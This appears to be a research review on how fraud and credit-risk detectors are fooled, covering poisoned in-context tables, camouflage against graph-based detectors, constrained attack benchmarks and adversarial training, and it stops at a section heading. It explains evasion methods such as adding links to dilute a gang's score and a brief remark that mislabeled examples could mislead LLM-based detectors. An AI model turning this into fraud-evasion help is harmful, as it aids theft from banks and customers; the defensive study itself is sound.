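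In the poisoning tests by Alparslan and by Nassiri and colleagues, the attacker can control what goes into the context, which an ordinary fraudster can't do directly. But if a bank added new payments to a live context and treated them as honest until someone complained, then within minutes a missed fraud could start helping the next one evade detection. The missed fraud wouldn't be an exact copy of the next one, because the amount, time and aggregated features would differ, so the effect might be much weaker than in these tests.

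A live context would also let the bank respond faster. Alparslan fixed 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's by adding a copy with the correct label. A bank could add a confirmed fraud to the context and start catching repeats immediately, without waiting one or two weeks to retrain.

Some fraud detectors based on language models work in a similar way. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) introduces one that looks up similar past transactions and gives them to the model as examples. A mislabeled near-copy of the transaction being checked would probably be among them. Fewer correct examples would be there to offset it than in a full table, but they would be the ones most similar to that transaction.

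## Can groups of accounts hide one another from a network-based detector?

The detectors described so far score a payment using its own fields and the card's history. A network-based detector also uses links between accounts, such as a shared phone. A gang can try to evade it by adding links, or whole accounts, that make its members look ordinary. This works much better in some cases than in others. In one series of simulated attacks, the share of frauds that a detector missed rose from 48% to 88% on one dataset, but only from 16% to 19% on another.

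### Scoring an account by its neighbours

Network-based detectors treat their data as a graph. The nodes may be accounts, cards, devices, merchants or reviews, and a link joins two related nodes, such as two accounts where one paid the other. Links help detect fraud because fraudsters reuse some of these nodes. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 customers, though any one of those follows would look harmless on its own.

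Suppose a detector scores an account by averaging the scores of its neighbours, the nodes it has links to. An account with four suspicious neighbours (0.9 each) and one ordinary one (0.1) gets:

(4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.74

If its owner adds links to five more ordinary accounts, the average falls to:

(4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.42

With a threshold of 0.5, the account now escapes detection, although it has kept every link to its gang. An account in a bigger gang needs more ordinary neighbours to escape. If it had eight suspicious neighbours, for example, it would need at least nine ordinary ones.

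A graph neural network (GNN) learns how to combine a node's own data with its neighbours':

new h_v = σ(W₁h_v + W₂ · mean of the neighbours' h + b)

Here h_v is the list of numbers that describes node v. It starts as the node's features. Training sets the weights W₁, W₂ and b, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The network repeats this step in each layer, so after two layers a node's numbers also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the node's numbers into a fraud score.

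Some GNNs use the sum or the maximum instead of the mean. In the example, the five extra links would leave the maximum at 0.9 and raise the sum from 3.7 to 4.2. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, wrote a program that proves whether any permitted change could flip a GNN's decision about a node. They found that networks using the mean were more vulnerable than the others. In Amazon review data, one added link was enough to make a fraudulent user look honest. Changing only the length of the username flipped the decision for 29.1% of the nodes they checked. A fraudster without access to the model would still have to find such changes.

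### FRAUDAR: making extra links useless

Researchers call the trick in the example "relation camouflage". Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed FRAUDAR, a detector for fake reviews and followers that provably resists it. They assume that customers pay a fraudster for fake links and that the fraudster knows the whole graph and how the detector works.

FRAUDAR looks for unusually dense groups of users and targets, such as products or followed accounts. It scores a group S by:

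g(S) = total weight of the links inside S / number of nodes in S

A link to a target with d links in total has weight 1 / log(d + 5). A link to a restaurant with 50 reviews therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as one to a restaurant with 10,000, which keeps popular places from looking suspicious just because they attract many honest reviews. The algorithm starts with every node in S and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least. It returns the highest-scoring group it has seen, and Hooi and colleagues proved that this group's score is at least half the best possible.

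If the fraudulent accounts also review a hundred famous restaurants, those links lead out of the group and add nothing to the total inside it. The weights inside the group don't change either, because each depends only on how many links the target has. The group's score therefore stays the same however much camouflage the fraudster adds. If the weights depended on how many links each user had, the fraudster could lower them by posting more reviews.

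The proof also limits how much fraud can stay hidden. A group of m fake accounts and n customers can escape only if its number of fake links is at most:

2(m + n) · g* · log(m/λ + 5)

Here g* is the score of the group that FRAUDAR returns, and λ is the smallest share of any customer's links that come from the fraudster. Hooi and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and found that, on TripAdvisor data, 50 fake accounts working for 100 to 1,000 products could make fewer than 2% of the possible links, or less than one fake review per product. The limit was looser on Amazon. It depends mainly on how dense the densest honest groups in the data are, since fraud has to stand out from them.

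In simulations, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake accounts and 200 customers to a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each account posted about eight fake reviews, FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 with or without camouflage. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a dense group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts. In a sample checked by hand, 57% of the followers were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts outside the group. Blocking the whole group might therefore have affected many honest users.

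The proof covers camouflage, but a gang can also make itself less dense. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* reports that FRAUDAR is susceptible to this. The gang then needs more accounts to deliver the same number of fake links, but some gangs can afford them. *A Contrast Metric for Fraud Detection in Rich Graphs* (Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, 2019) describes fraudsters who buy large pools of accounts and dedicated IP addresses. It also reports that methods which maximise a group's average number of links tend to flag too many nodes, which adds manual checks.

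### CARE-GNN: choosing which neighbours to trust

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, took a different approach and taught a GNN to ignore misleading neighbours. Their detector, CARE-GNN, works in four steps:

1. A small classifier estimates from each node's own features how likely it is to be fraudulent.
2. For each type of link, CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by how close their estimates are to the node's own, and keeps only the closest share p.
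3. During training, it moves p up or down by 0.02, depending on whether the neighbours it keeps have become more similar.
4. It averages the remaining neighbours for each type of link, then combines the types, giving more weight to those with a higher p.

Separating the types of link matters because some are much more informative than others. In Dou and colleagues' Yelp data, reviews by the same user nearly always had the same label. But when links joined reviews of the same product with the same star rating, only 5% of a fake review's neighbours were also fake. Dou and colleagues interpret this as successful camouflage, though a fake review of a busy restaurant would have many honest neighbours even without any attempt to hide.

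ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fraud above a random honest node, so guessing gives 50%. On Yelp, CARE-GNN reached a ROC-AUC of 75.7%, compared with 54.0% for GraphSAGE, a standard GNN. On Amazon, the figures were 89.7% and 75.3%, but CARE-GNN's small classifier, which uses no links, did about as well there as the full model. The frauds in both datasets predated CARE-GNN, so these results don't show how well it would detect fraudsters who were trying to evade it.

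The filter is vulnerable because it relies on the account's own features. Suppose it keeps the most similar half of the account's four suspicious and six ordinary neighbours. If the account's own estimate is 0.8, the filter keeps all four suspicious neighbours and one ordinary one, and the average returns to 0.74. But if the fraudster has made the account's features look ordinary, with an estimate of 0.2, the filter keeps five ordinary neighbours and the average is 0.1, which is lower than the 0.42 without a filter. A fraudster who combines mimicry with extra links could therefore benefit from the filter.

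*Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example from a production system. A new fraudulent record joined a cluster of customer records with similar card details and phone numbers. One record in the cluster belonged to a verified fraudster. CARE-GNN scored the new record 42 out of 100, and the paper's own detector scored it 61. The example shows that a link to a known fraudster doesn't guarantee a high score, though one case isn't enough to establish which detector is better.

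How well filters work also depends on the data. *CAMERA* (2026) reports that methods which remove links between dissimilar nodes did well on Reddit but poorly on Instagram.

### Gangs that add new nodes

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested three fraud-specific GNNs, CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA, against coordinated gangs. Like CARE-GNN, PC-GNN selects neighbours, while GAGA sorts them into groups before combining them. The simulated gang can't change existing links, so it adds new nodes around its members. It knows the graph and some of the labels but has no access to the detector, so it trains a simple GNN as a surrogate. It uses an attack program, MonTi, to design all the new nodes and their links together.

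The three datasets contain 16,488 news articles, 45,900 Yelp reviews and 122,792 insurance claims. A gang might be a set of fake reviews by one user, or fake news articles that the same person shared. The table shows the share of the gangs' frauds that each detector missed. The middle column gives the best result among four earlier attack methods, some of which ran out of memory or time.

| Data | Detector | Before attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
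|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48% | 61% | 88% |
| News | PC-GNN | 56% | 66% | 89% |
| News | GAGA | 22% | 26% | 41% |
| Yelp | CARE-GNN | 30% | 35% | 56% |
| Yelp | PC-GNN | 59% | 64% | 94% |
| Yelp | GAGA | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Insurance | GAGA | 16% | 23% | 27% |

The attack did the least damage on the insurance data, which are the closest to payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no features of insurance claims gave the attacker less freedom than the continuous features in the other datasets. The damage also depended on the detector. In a separate test, where the surrogate had the same design as the target, two standard GNNs under attack missed 99% and 100% of the insurance frauds, while those designed for fraud detection missed 21% to 35%.

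The attack had to add several times as many articles or reviews as it hid. On average, a news gang added 52 articles, with about 2,360 links, to hide around a dozen fake ones, and a Yelp gang added 25 reviews, with about 2,120 links, to hide around five. MonTi can choose each link separately, which a real reviewer can't do because a new review of a restaurant is linked to all the other reviews of it from that month, whether or not those links help. A payment fraudster would also struggle to see the bank's graph.

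MonTi's attack didn't depend on careful design. When Choi and colleagues replaced its links with random ones, CARE-GNN still missed 80% of the fake news. When they kept the links but copied the new articles' features from random real ones, it missed 78%.

Choi and colleagues also conclude that large gangs are more dangerous. CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for news gangs with at most ten articles in and directly around them, and from 55% to 99% for those with more than 1,000. But the experiment gave each small gang one new article and each large gang at least 50, so the larger increase may come from the number of articles added rather than the size of the gang.

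As with poisoned tables, a defender would learn little from overall error rates, because the detectors' errors on other articles, reviews and claims hardly changed. Choi and colleagues suggest defending by looking for groups within a node's neighbourhood, but they didn't test this.

### Do newer defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

Many defences look for a property that distinguishes fake links from real ones. According to *GPromptShield* (2026), an attacker who knows the property can usually defeat these defences by making fake links that match real ones in that property.

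In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) built artificial payment networks with about 49,000 transactions and let an attacker who knew the trained detector redirect 10% of them. The detector's PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. They then made the attacker keep the number of short loops, such as A paying B and B paying A, almost unchanged, so that a monitor counting loops would detect little change. This constraint reduced the drop in PR-AUC by less than one percentage point.

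Their own defence is to train the detector on attacked networks, a form of adversarial training. The retrained detector had a PR-AUC of about 88% against an attacker who also knew the retrained version. They ran a more realistic test on IBM's simulated money-laundering data, where launderers could redirect only their own illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts. The undefended detector lost up to a fifth of its PR-AUC when launderers redirected half of those payments, but less than 5% when they redirected one in twenty. After adversarial training, the larger attack did about as much damage as random redirection had done to the undefended detector. The training changed performance without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

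This is good evidence that the defence doesn't rely on secrecy. But Heijmans and colleagues used the same attack method for training and testing, so a launderer using another method might do better. The launderers also couldn't open new accounts, unlike the gangs in Choi and colleagues' experiments. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested added nodes in a related field, where training on mild attacks helped against stronger ones, though no detector caught everything.

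Komarov (2026), in *Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control*, also trains on simulated attacks, but these change a payment's features and not the links, so the tests don't show whether a gang could hide its members. The detector combines a GNN with a model of each account's payment sequence. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 76.4% for the next-best model. However, only 4.8% of the payments were fraudulent, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 95%. It is also unclear how the training affects accuracy when there is no attack. Komarov writes that it lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, but the detailed results show an increase of 0.8 points.

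### Which links are hard to fake?

Hooi and colleagues assume that a fraudulent account can link to anything, but that its customers can't easily get links from honest users. Payments are similar, because anyone can send £1 to a stranger or buy a coffee from a popular chain, but getting strangers to send money is much harder. A detector should therefore give little credit for outgoing links to ordinary accounts.

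Incoming links from honest customers don't always show that an account is honest. Scam victims are honest customers who send money to the criminal's account, so a detector that counted every such payment as evidence of honesty would lower the criminal's fraud score. A criminal who takes over a real account also gets its years of genuine links. FRAUDAR handled hijacked accounts well in simulations because it ignores a user's other links, but a detector that averages neighbours might handle them less well.

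Fraudsters may find it more expensive to avoid links than to add them. They need a second account to break the link between two fake reviews by the same user, and a second phone to stop two accounts from sharing one. Links that cost money to avoid are probably the most useful to a bank, but they also catch honest people. Members of a family may share a phone, and one person's fraud could then raise everyone's score.

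## How should resistance to manipulation be measured?

Researchers usually measure a detector's resistance by running an attack program against it and counting how many altered records change its decision. The count is useful only if each altered record could come from a real payment or application and the attacker could make the changes. Tests that don't check both conditions can make a detector look far weaker or safer than it is.

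### Feasible records and mutable features

Loan data provide a clear example of an impossible record, because a formula links the monthly instalment to the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A £10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months costs £332 a month. Suppose an attack program lowers the risk score by reducing the loan to £9,500 while leaving the instalment at £332. A £9,500 loan on the same terms would cost about £316 a month, so no such loan exists, and the lender's software could reject the record before the model scores it.

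Categories cause a similar problem. Models need numbers, so developers often give each option its own column (one-hot encoding). A Visa payment then has a 1 in the Visa column and a 0 in the Mastercard column. A program designed for images might change these to 0.9 and 0.1, but a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it is feasible. For example, many real applicants have a better credit history, but a borrower can't edit the credit bureau's files. Researchers represent these limits with a mutability mask, a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for the rest. The attack program multiplies each proposed change by its mask value, so features marked 0 don't change.

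Masks, which freeze some features and let the attacker change others, suit loan applications better than card payments, because a card fraudster changes aggregated features only indirectly. A mask that freezes these features makes the simulated attacker too weak, but leaving them free allows impossible values. A payment test should recompute the aggregated features from each proposed payment, as Carminati and colleagues did in their bank experiment.

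### Attacks that obey the rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, showed how much an attack's success depends on when the program applies the rules. They attacked a neural network trained on data from the American lender Lending Club. A standard gradient attack changed the network's decision for 22% of the loans it had rejected, but every altered record broke a rule. The researchers then used a solver to repair the records, and the few that became valid no longer fooled the network.

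Their own program, MoEvA2 (later MOEVA), accounts for the rules throughout its search. It starts with copies of a rejected application, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that best combine a low score, a small change and few broken rules. It succeeded for 97.48% of the rejected applications. Testing with only the standard attack would have made the network look safe.

Gradient attacks can work too if they repair the record after every step. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD, which does this and also takes smaller steps when it stops making progress. Against one neural network for loans, CAPGD reduced accuracy on risky applications from 68.3% to 0.2%, while an older constrained gradient attack did not reduce it at all. But CAPGD had no effect on any of five networks that detect hijacked computers, while MOEVA reduced the accuracy of one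 of them from 96.1% to zero. The researchers therefore recommend running CAPGD first, because it is fast, and then running MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails.

### FraudBench: one detector, several answers

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, compares these ways of testing on financial data. It uses four public datasets:

- the public set of European card payments from 2013, with 0.17% fraud
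- 590,540 online payments (IEEE-CIS), with 3.5% fraud
- 1,296,675 simulated card payments (Sparkov), with 0.6% fraud
- 1,340,968 Lending Club loans, of which 20% ended in default

The three model families are a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, needs gradients, so Zeng and colleagues used it mostly on the neural network. Two other attacks, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, need only the model's outputs.

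They ran CAPGD in four ways. The first ignored the rules, and the second discarded the impossible records from the results of the first. The third repaired records during the search, and the fourth also applied a mutability mask. A feasible flip is an altered record that obeys the rules and changes the model's decision. The table gives averages over three runs for the undefended neural network.

| Data | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, rules ignored | PR-AUC, repair and mask | Feasible flips, filtered afterwards | Feasible flips, repair | Feasible flips, repair and mask |
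|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering made the network look almost immune because only about one flip in a thousand obeyed the rules. An attack that followed the rules from the start found more than 700 times as many feasible flips. On Sparkov, ignoring the rules made the network look too vulnerable. Its PR-AUC fell to almost nothing under an attack that ignored them, but only from 0.626 to 0.501 when the attacker had to submit possible payments.

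The 2013 card payments served as a control. Their anonymised fields left no meaningful rules to apply, and filtering changed nothing.

The mask increased the number of feasible flips on the loan data, although it gives the attacker fewer options. The total number of flips hardly changed, but more of the flipped records were valid. Without the mask, about 2,830 decisions flipped but only 73% of those records were valid, because the repair step mainly corrected the instalment. The mask probably helped by freezing other fields that the attack had been changing to impossible combinations, such as more open accounts than total accounts.

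PR-AUC alone would not have shown any of this, because it was 0.105 on the loan data whether or not the attack obeyed the rules. With a default rate of 20%, the lowest possible PR-AUC is about 0.11, which a model gets by ranking every default below every repaid loan. The attacks had pushed the ranking about as low as it could go, so PR-AUC couldn't show a difference between them.

### Overlap between mutable and predictive features

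The mask had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where it cut feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on. Borrowers choose the loan amount and report their own income, and both affect the risk score. In IEEE-CIS, much of the predictive information is in fields that the researchers assumed a fraudster can't change.

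A bank can measure how much its detector relies on features that fraudsters can change, without running an attack, by training a second model without those features and comparing the two models' accuracy. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, did this for three datasets. Accuracy barely changed for a detector of Twitter bots, from 77.5% to 77.3%, but fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where guessing would get about 50%. The second model is also a baseline for judging defences. It can't be manipulated through the features it ignores, so a defence that is less accurate than this model isn't worth using.

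However, the 4.3 flips on IEEE-CIS shouldn't reassure anyone much, because FraudBench lets each processed value change by at most 0.1. For an amount, that means a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were £200, a thief ordering a £240 phone could go no lower than £220. For a category, an attack could lower the Visa column from 1 to 0.9 and raise the Mastercard column to 0.1, but the repair step would then turn the payment back into a Visa payment. By this arithmetic, the constrained attacks could never change a category.

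A real fraudster can use another card or device. On IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues let a simulated attacker completely change the card type, email domain and device type, but nothing else. The attacker could also see the detector's scores and query it freely, which is a large advantage. Against the neural network TabNet, the attack succeeded for close to 100% of the test examples. The two studies used different models, so the gap isn't only due to the limits on changes, but a test that rules out new devices probably misses much of what a fraudster can do.

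### What the defence results show

Zeng and colleagues also compared adversarial training with two other defences, clipping and the ensemble, under the most realistic version of the attack available for each dataset. Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. The table gives PR-AUC under attack.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
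|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| 2013 card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On the loan data, its PR-AUC under attack was 0.316, slightly higher than the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack. The training may have worked that well, or CAPGD may have been less effective against the retrained network for some other reason. The defender trained on examples generated by CAPGD, so a test with MOEVA, a different attack, would help to show which explanation is right.

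Clipping didn't help because the attack changes values by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely takes them past the limit. Clipping also removes information about genuinely unusual payments, which may be why it made the Sparkov detector worse.

The ensemble's results are harder to interpret. It did very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, but it includes XGBoost, which has no gradient for CAPGD to follow, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how the constrained attack dealt with that. It came first on the 2013 payments, but that test set had only about ten frauds, because they used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. Even without an attack, the neural network's PR-AUC on these payments varied widely between the three runs (standard deviation 0.189).

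### What FraudBench leaves out

The most striking result, the jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3, comes from loans rather than fraud, and a borrower who defaults may have been honest. The result is good evidence that filtering can mislead, but it doesn't show how often card fraud would succeed.

The benchmark also counts flips that aren't missed frauds. It counts any record for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x is the original and x′ the altered version, including honest payments that the model newly flags. The Sparkov test set should contain about 156 frauds, yet Square Attack flipped 163 of the neural network's decisions, so some of those flips almost certainly involved honest payments. Such flips could matter to someone trying to disrupt a bank, but they don't help a thief get a fraudulent purchase approved.

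Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few for such rare events, and that their limit on changes does not account for how much money each change costs the attacker. Changing a loan amount by a tenth of a standard deviation counts the same as changing any other feature by that much, even if one change costs nothing and the other costs hundreds of pounds.

### Are trees harder to fool than neural networks?

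When Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack without rules, XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC on three of the four datasets. On IEEE-CIS it had the lowest, at 0.037 compared with 0.109 for the neural network. After filtering, XGBoost had the highest PR-AUC there, at 0.548 compared with 0.432. They take this reversal as evidence that the test method can determine which model a bank chooses.

The filtered ranking is weak evidence of resistance, though. On the three datasets with rules, filtering undid nearly all of the attack's effect on the neural network, leaving its scores within 0.003 of those without an attack. The ranking therefore mostly shows which model is more accurate when nobody attacks. FraudBench didn't run a constrained version of Square Attack, so it can't show how XGBoost compares with a neural network against an attacker who obeys the rules.

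Lunghi and colleagues found a much clearer difference with FRAUD-RLA, which succeeded far less often against a random forest than against a neural network that caught about as much ordinary fraud. Similarly, in the loan experiment, MoEvA2 succeeded for 41.51% of the rejected loans against a random forest, compared with 97.48% against the neural network, although both models ranked ordinary applications equally well.

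These results don't contradict FraudBench, which tested XGBoost, not random forests. Both models use decision trees, but Carminati and colleagues found XGBoost missed far more of their simulated attacks than a random forest did, and almost as many as a neural network. A bank using XGBoost therefore shouldn't assume its detector resists manipulation as well as a random forest would.

Trees can also look robust because the attack doesn't suit them. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost on phishing data and averaged its accuracy over attacks of increasing strength. The average was about 0.98 under an attack called ZOO and 0.36 under Square Attack. ZOO makes tiny changes to the features and measures how the score responds, but a tree's score usually stays the same, so ZOO ended up changing the features almost at random. The gap is even larger in FraudBench,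 where XGBoost's PR-AUC on the 2013 card payments was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, although HopSkipJump may have made larger changes.

Tree-based models sometimes pass a much stricter test. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, a random forest and XGBoost still caught more than 99% of altered attacks. The researchers then used a solver to search for evasions that their attack programs might have missed, and concluded that the trees were robust to the changes the study allowed. Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker change every feature, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

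Differences within a model family can be just as large. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 neural networks on five tasks, including credit scoring. Five designs correctly rejected between 66.4% and 69.5% of the risky loans without an attack, but between 0% and 53.6% under a combination of CAPGD and MOEVA. A bank choosing between them on their accuracy without an attack could easily have picked one that rejected no risky loans under attack. The benchmark also found that results from attacks without rules poorly predicted results from attacks with them, which supports the main finding of FraudBench.

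### What a sound test reports

For a bank, the most useful figure is the share of attempted frauds that get through at the threshold it uses in practice. The test should alter the frauds and leave honest payments unchanged. TabularBench comes close to this: it alters only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, and it counts impossible records as failed attacks. But a model that rejected every loan would get a perfect score on that class, so the test should also report the false alarm rate. A bank that can review only a fixed number of alerts should compare detectors when they flag the same number of payments.

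Some tools meant to account for implausible records combine all their measures into one score, which can hide those records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, which gives less weight to implausible records. But it penalizes an invalid category only if the record is already far from the original, so a payment whose card network is nine-tenths Visa could still count in full. It's safer to count impossible records as failed attacks and report their number separately.

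The number of missed frauds is also a poor measure of the money lost. Suppose one detector misses 30 frauds averaging £50, and another misses 10 averaging £400. The second misses fewer frauds but loses £4,000, compared with £1,500 for the first. Kireev and colleagues measure the attacker's profit by subtracting the cost of the changes from the value of the fraud. On IEEE-CIS, a successful attack made between about $10 and $125 on average, depending on the model. These figures rely on estimated prices for changes such as using a different type of card. They also leave out failed attempts, so they're probably too high for a thief who loses a card with each decline.

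Defenders need to measure losses from actual outcomes, not from the model's own estimates. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that small changes to credit data reduced ROC-AUC by about 10.6% and raised expected loss by about 5%. Expected loss multiplies each borrower's probability of default by the amount the lender would lose. If that probability comes from the model under attack, a borrower who tricks the model into giving a low estimate reduces the calculated expected loss without changing the real loss.

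Finally, the attacker in the test has to know about the defence and adjust to it. For example, Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021 adding features computed from pairs of existing ones, such as whether exactly one of the two is above average. An attack program then has to keep the new features consistent with the old, and MoEvA2's success rate against the loan network fell from 97.48% to 80.43%. A real borrower wouldn't have this difficulty, because the lender's software would compute the new features automatically. An attack that recalculated them after every change might therefore reverse some of that drop.

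Attackers may also make bigger changes than the defender expected. When the same researchers tested adversarial training, they let the attacker change records four times as much as the simulated attacks in the training data did. MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85.20% of the loans against the retrained neural network, but on only 3.90% against the retrained random forest.

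## Does training on simulated attacks make a detector harder to fool?

Training on simulated attacks usually makes a detector harder to fool with attacks of the same kind, but it may do little against other kinds. In a large test on card payments, an undefended detector lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks, and under the strongest ones it did no better than random guessing. Training on simulated attacks prevented losses on that scale, but made the detector 4% to 7% worse when nobody attacked.

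### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest total error on past payments. Adversarial training assumes that fraudsters will respond to the model. For each fraud x, let A(x) be the set of altered versions that the fraudster could submit instead, and let L measure the model's error. The bank then looks for the model that solves:

min over f of [ Σ L(f(x), 0) over honest payments + Σ max L(f(x′), 1) over frauds, with x′ in A(x) ]

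The "max" is the fraudster's choice of the version with the lowest score, and the "min" is the bank's choice of model. Suppose the detector gives the £240 phone order a score of 0.62, but would give a £150 order 0.35. Ordinary training calculates the error from the 0.62 score. Adversarial training uses the 0.35 score, which gives a larger error, so the model has to get better at catching the £150 order too. Adversarial training leaves honest payments unchanged because honest customers aren't trying to change their scores.

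The result depends heavily on the size of A(x). If the set is too small, fraudsters will find changes that the bank didn't prepare for. If it's so large that every fraud could look exactly like an ordinary purchase, the model can catch every fraud only by flagging ordinary purchases too.

Nobody can usually solve this problem exactly, so developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Train a detector.
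2. Search for altered frauds that get past it.
3. Label them as fraud and add them to the training data.
4. Train again, and repeat until the search finds little that is new.

One round of training on simulated attacks isn't enough, because each new model may have different weaknesses. The search for attacks can use the gradient if the model is a neural network. Decision trees have no gradient, so attacks on them have to be found by trying different values and checking which ones lower the score.

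### From spam filters to card fraud

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) studies this loop in general form. Its search picks a feature at random, makes the change that helps the attacker most, and moves on to another. It weighs a lower score against a penalty for the change, and restarts from several random points in case it gets stuck. The search follows the gradient for continuous features, but when a feature has a limited set of possible values, it tries them all and needs no gradient.

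The loop also has a proven but limited guarantee. It stops when the search finds no new altered examples to add to the training data. By then the data include the attack's best response to the final model, so the model's error under that attack can't exceed its total error on the data. The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it fails if real attackers find better changes than the search does. It also fails if the developer later removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance between the classes.

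In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the retraining loop usually finished within 5 to 20 rounds. The retrained models performed almost equally well no matter how easy it was to alter an example, and they were never significantly worse on unaltered data. The loop handled 2,000 features, while an earlier method that solved the problem more directly could handle only 10 to 30.

Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten malicious emails past a spam filter. The people were much less successful than the attack programs, so simulated attacks may exaggerate the danger from human criminals. Training on a model of how those people behaved still made the filter harder to fool.

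In 2017, Zeager and colleagues applied a similar idea to real card transactions, with a logistic regression model as the detector. According to the University of Virginia, where the project took place, they worked out which strategy would get the most fraud past the model, assumed that fraudsters would use that strategy, and adapted the model accordingly. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) reports that their retrained classifiers did better than ones that were not retrained.

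### Carrying a change through to the aggregated features

These methods alter the model's features directly, which can give the aggregated features values that no real payments would produce. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues at Feedzai, 2023) avoids this by altering only the raw features and then updating the aggregated ones to match.

Some updates are simple. If the fraudster lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the card's total for the last hour falls from 1,200 to 1,150. The program then recalculates anything that depends on that total, such as a ratio. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the payment count resets to 1.

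Changing a payment's time is harder, because it affects which other payments fall inside the time window. Recalculating everything for each attempt would take too long, so Melo and colleagues used estimates. For features based on many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales count, they looked up the average value at the new time. For features based on few payments, such as those for one card, they trained models to predict how a delay would change the value. They discarded the features that these models predicted badly, and doing so barely affected the detector.

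They also gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by less than a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Making every change in full, with a completely different card, costs 100. A limit of 30 therefore rules out a new card but allows many combinations of the cheaper changes. Melo and colleagues call these costs illustrative.

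The best of the searches tested tries a range of values for every feature, makes the single change that lowers the score most, and repeats this until it reaches the cost limit or no change helps. It looks for the lowest score within that limit, so it doesn't always find the lowest-cost way past the detector. A version that looked for the largest fall in score per unit of cost did worse than 500 random guesses under most cost limits. The random guesses got about 20% to 80% of frauds through, depending on the limit, and changing cards was especially effective.

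After each search, the program replaces some of the frauds in the training data with their altered versions, still labelled as fraud, and adds more trees to the detector. It then attacks a separate set of payments and stops when the detector's performance on them stabilises. Altering 5% of the training frauds was enough. Larger shares improved resistance faster at first, but ended at about the same level and harmed performance on unaltered payments more.

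### What the defence gains and costs

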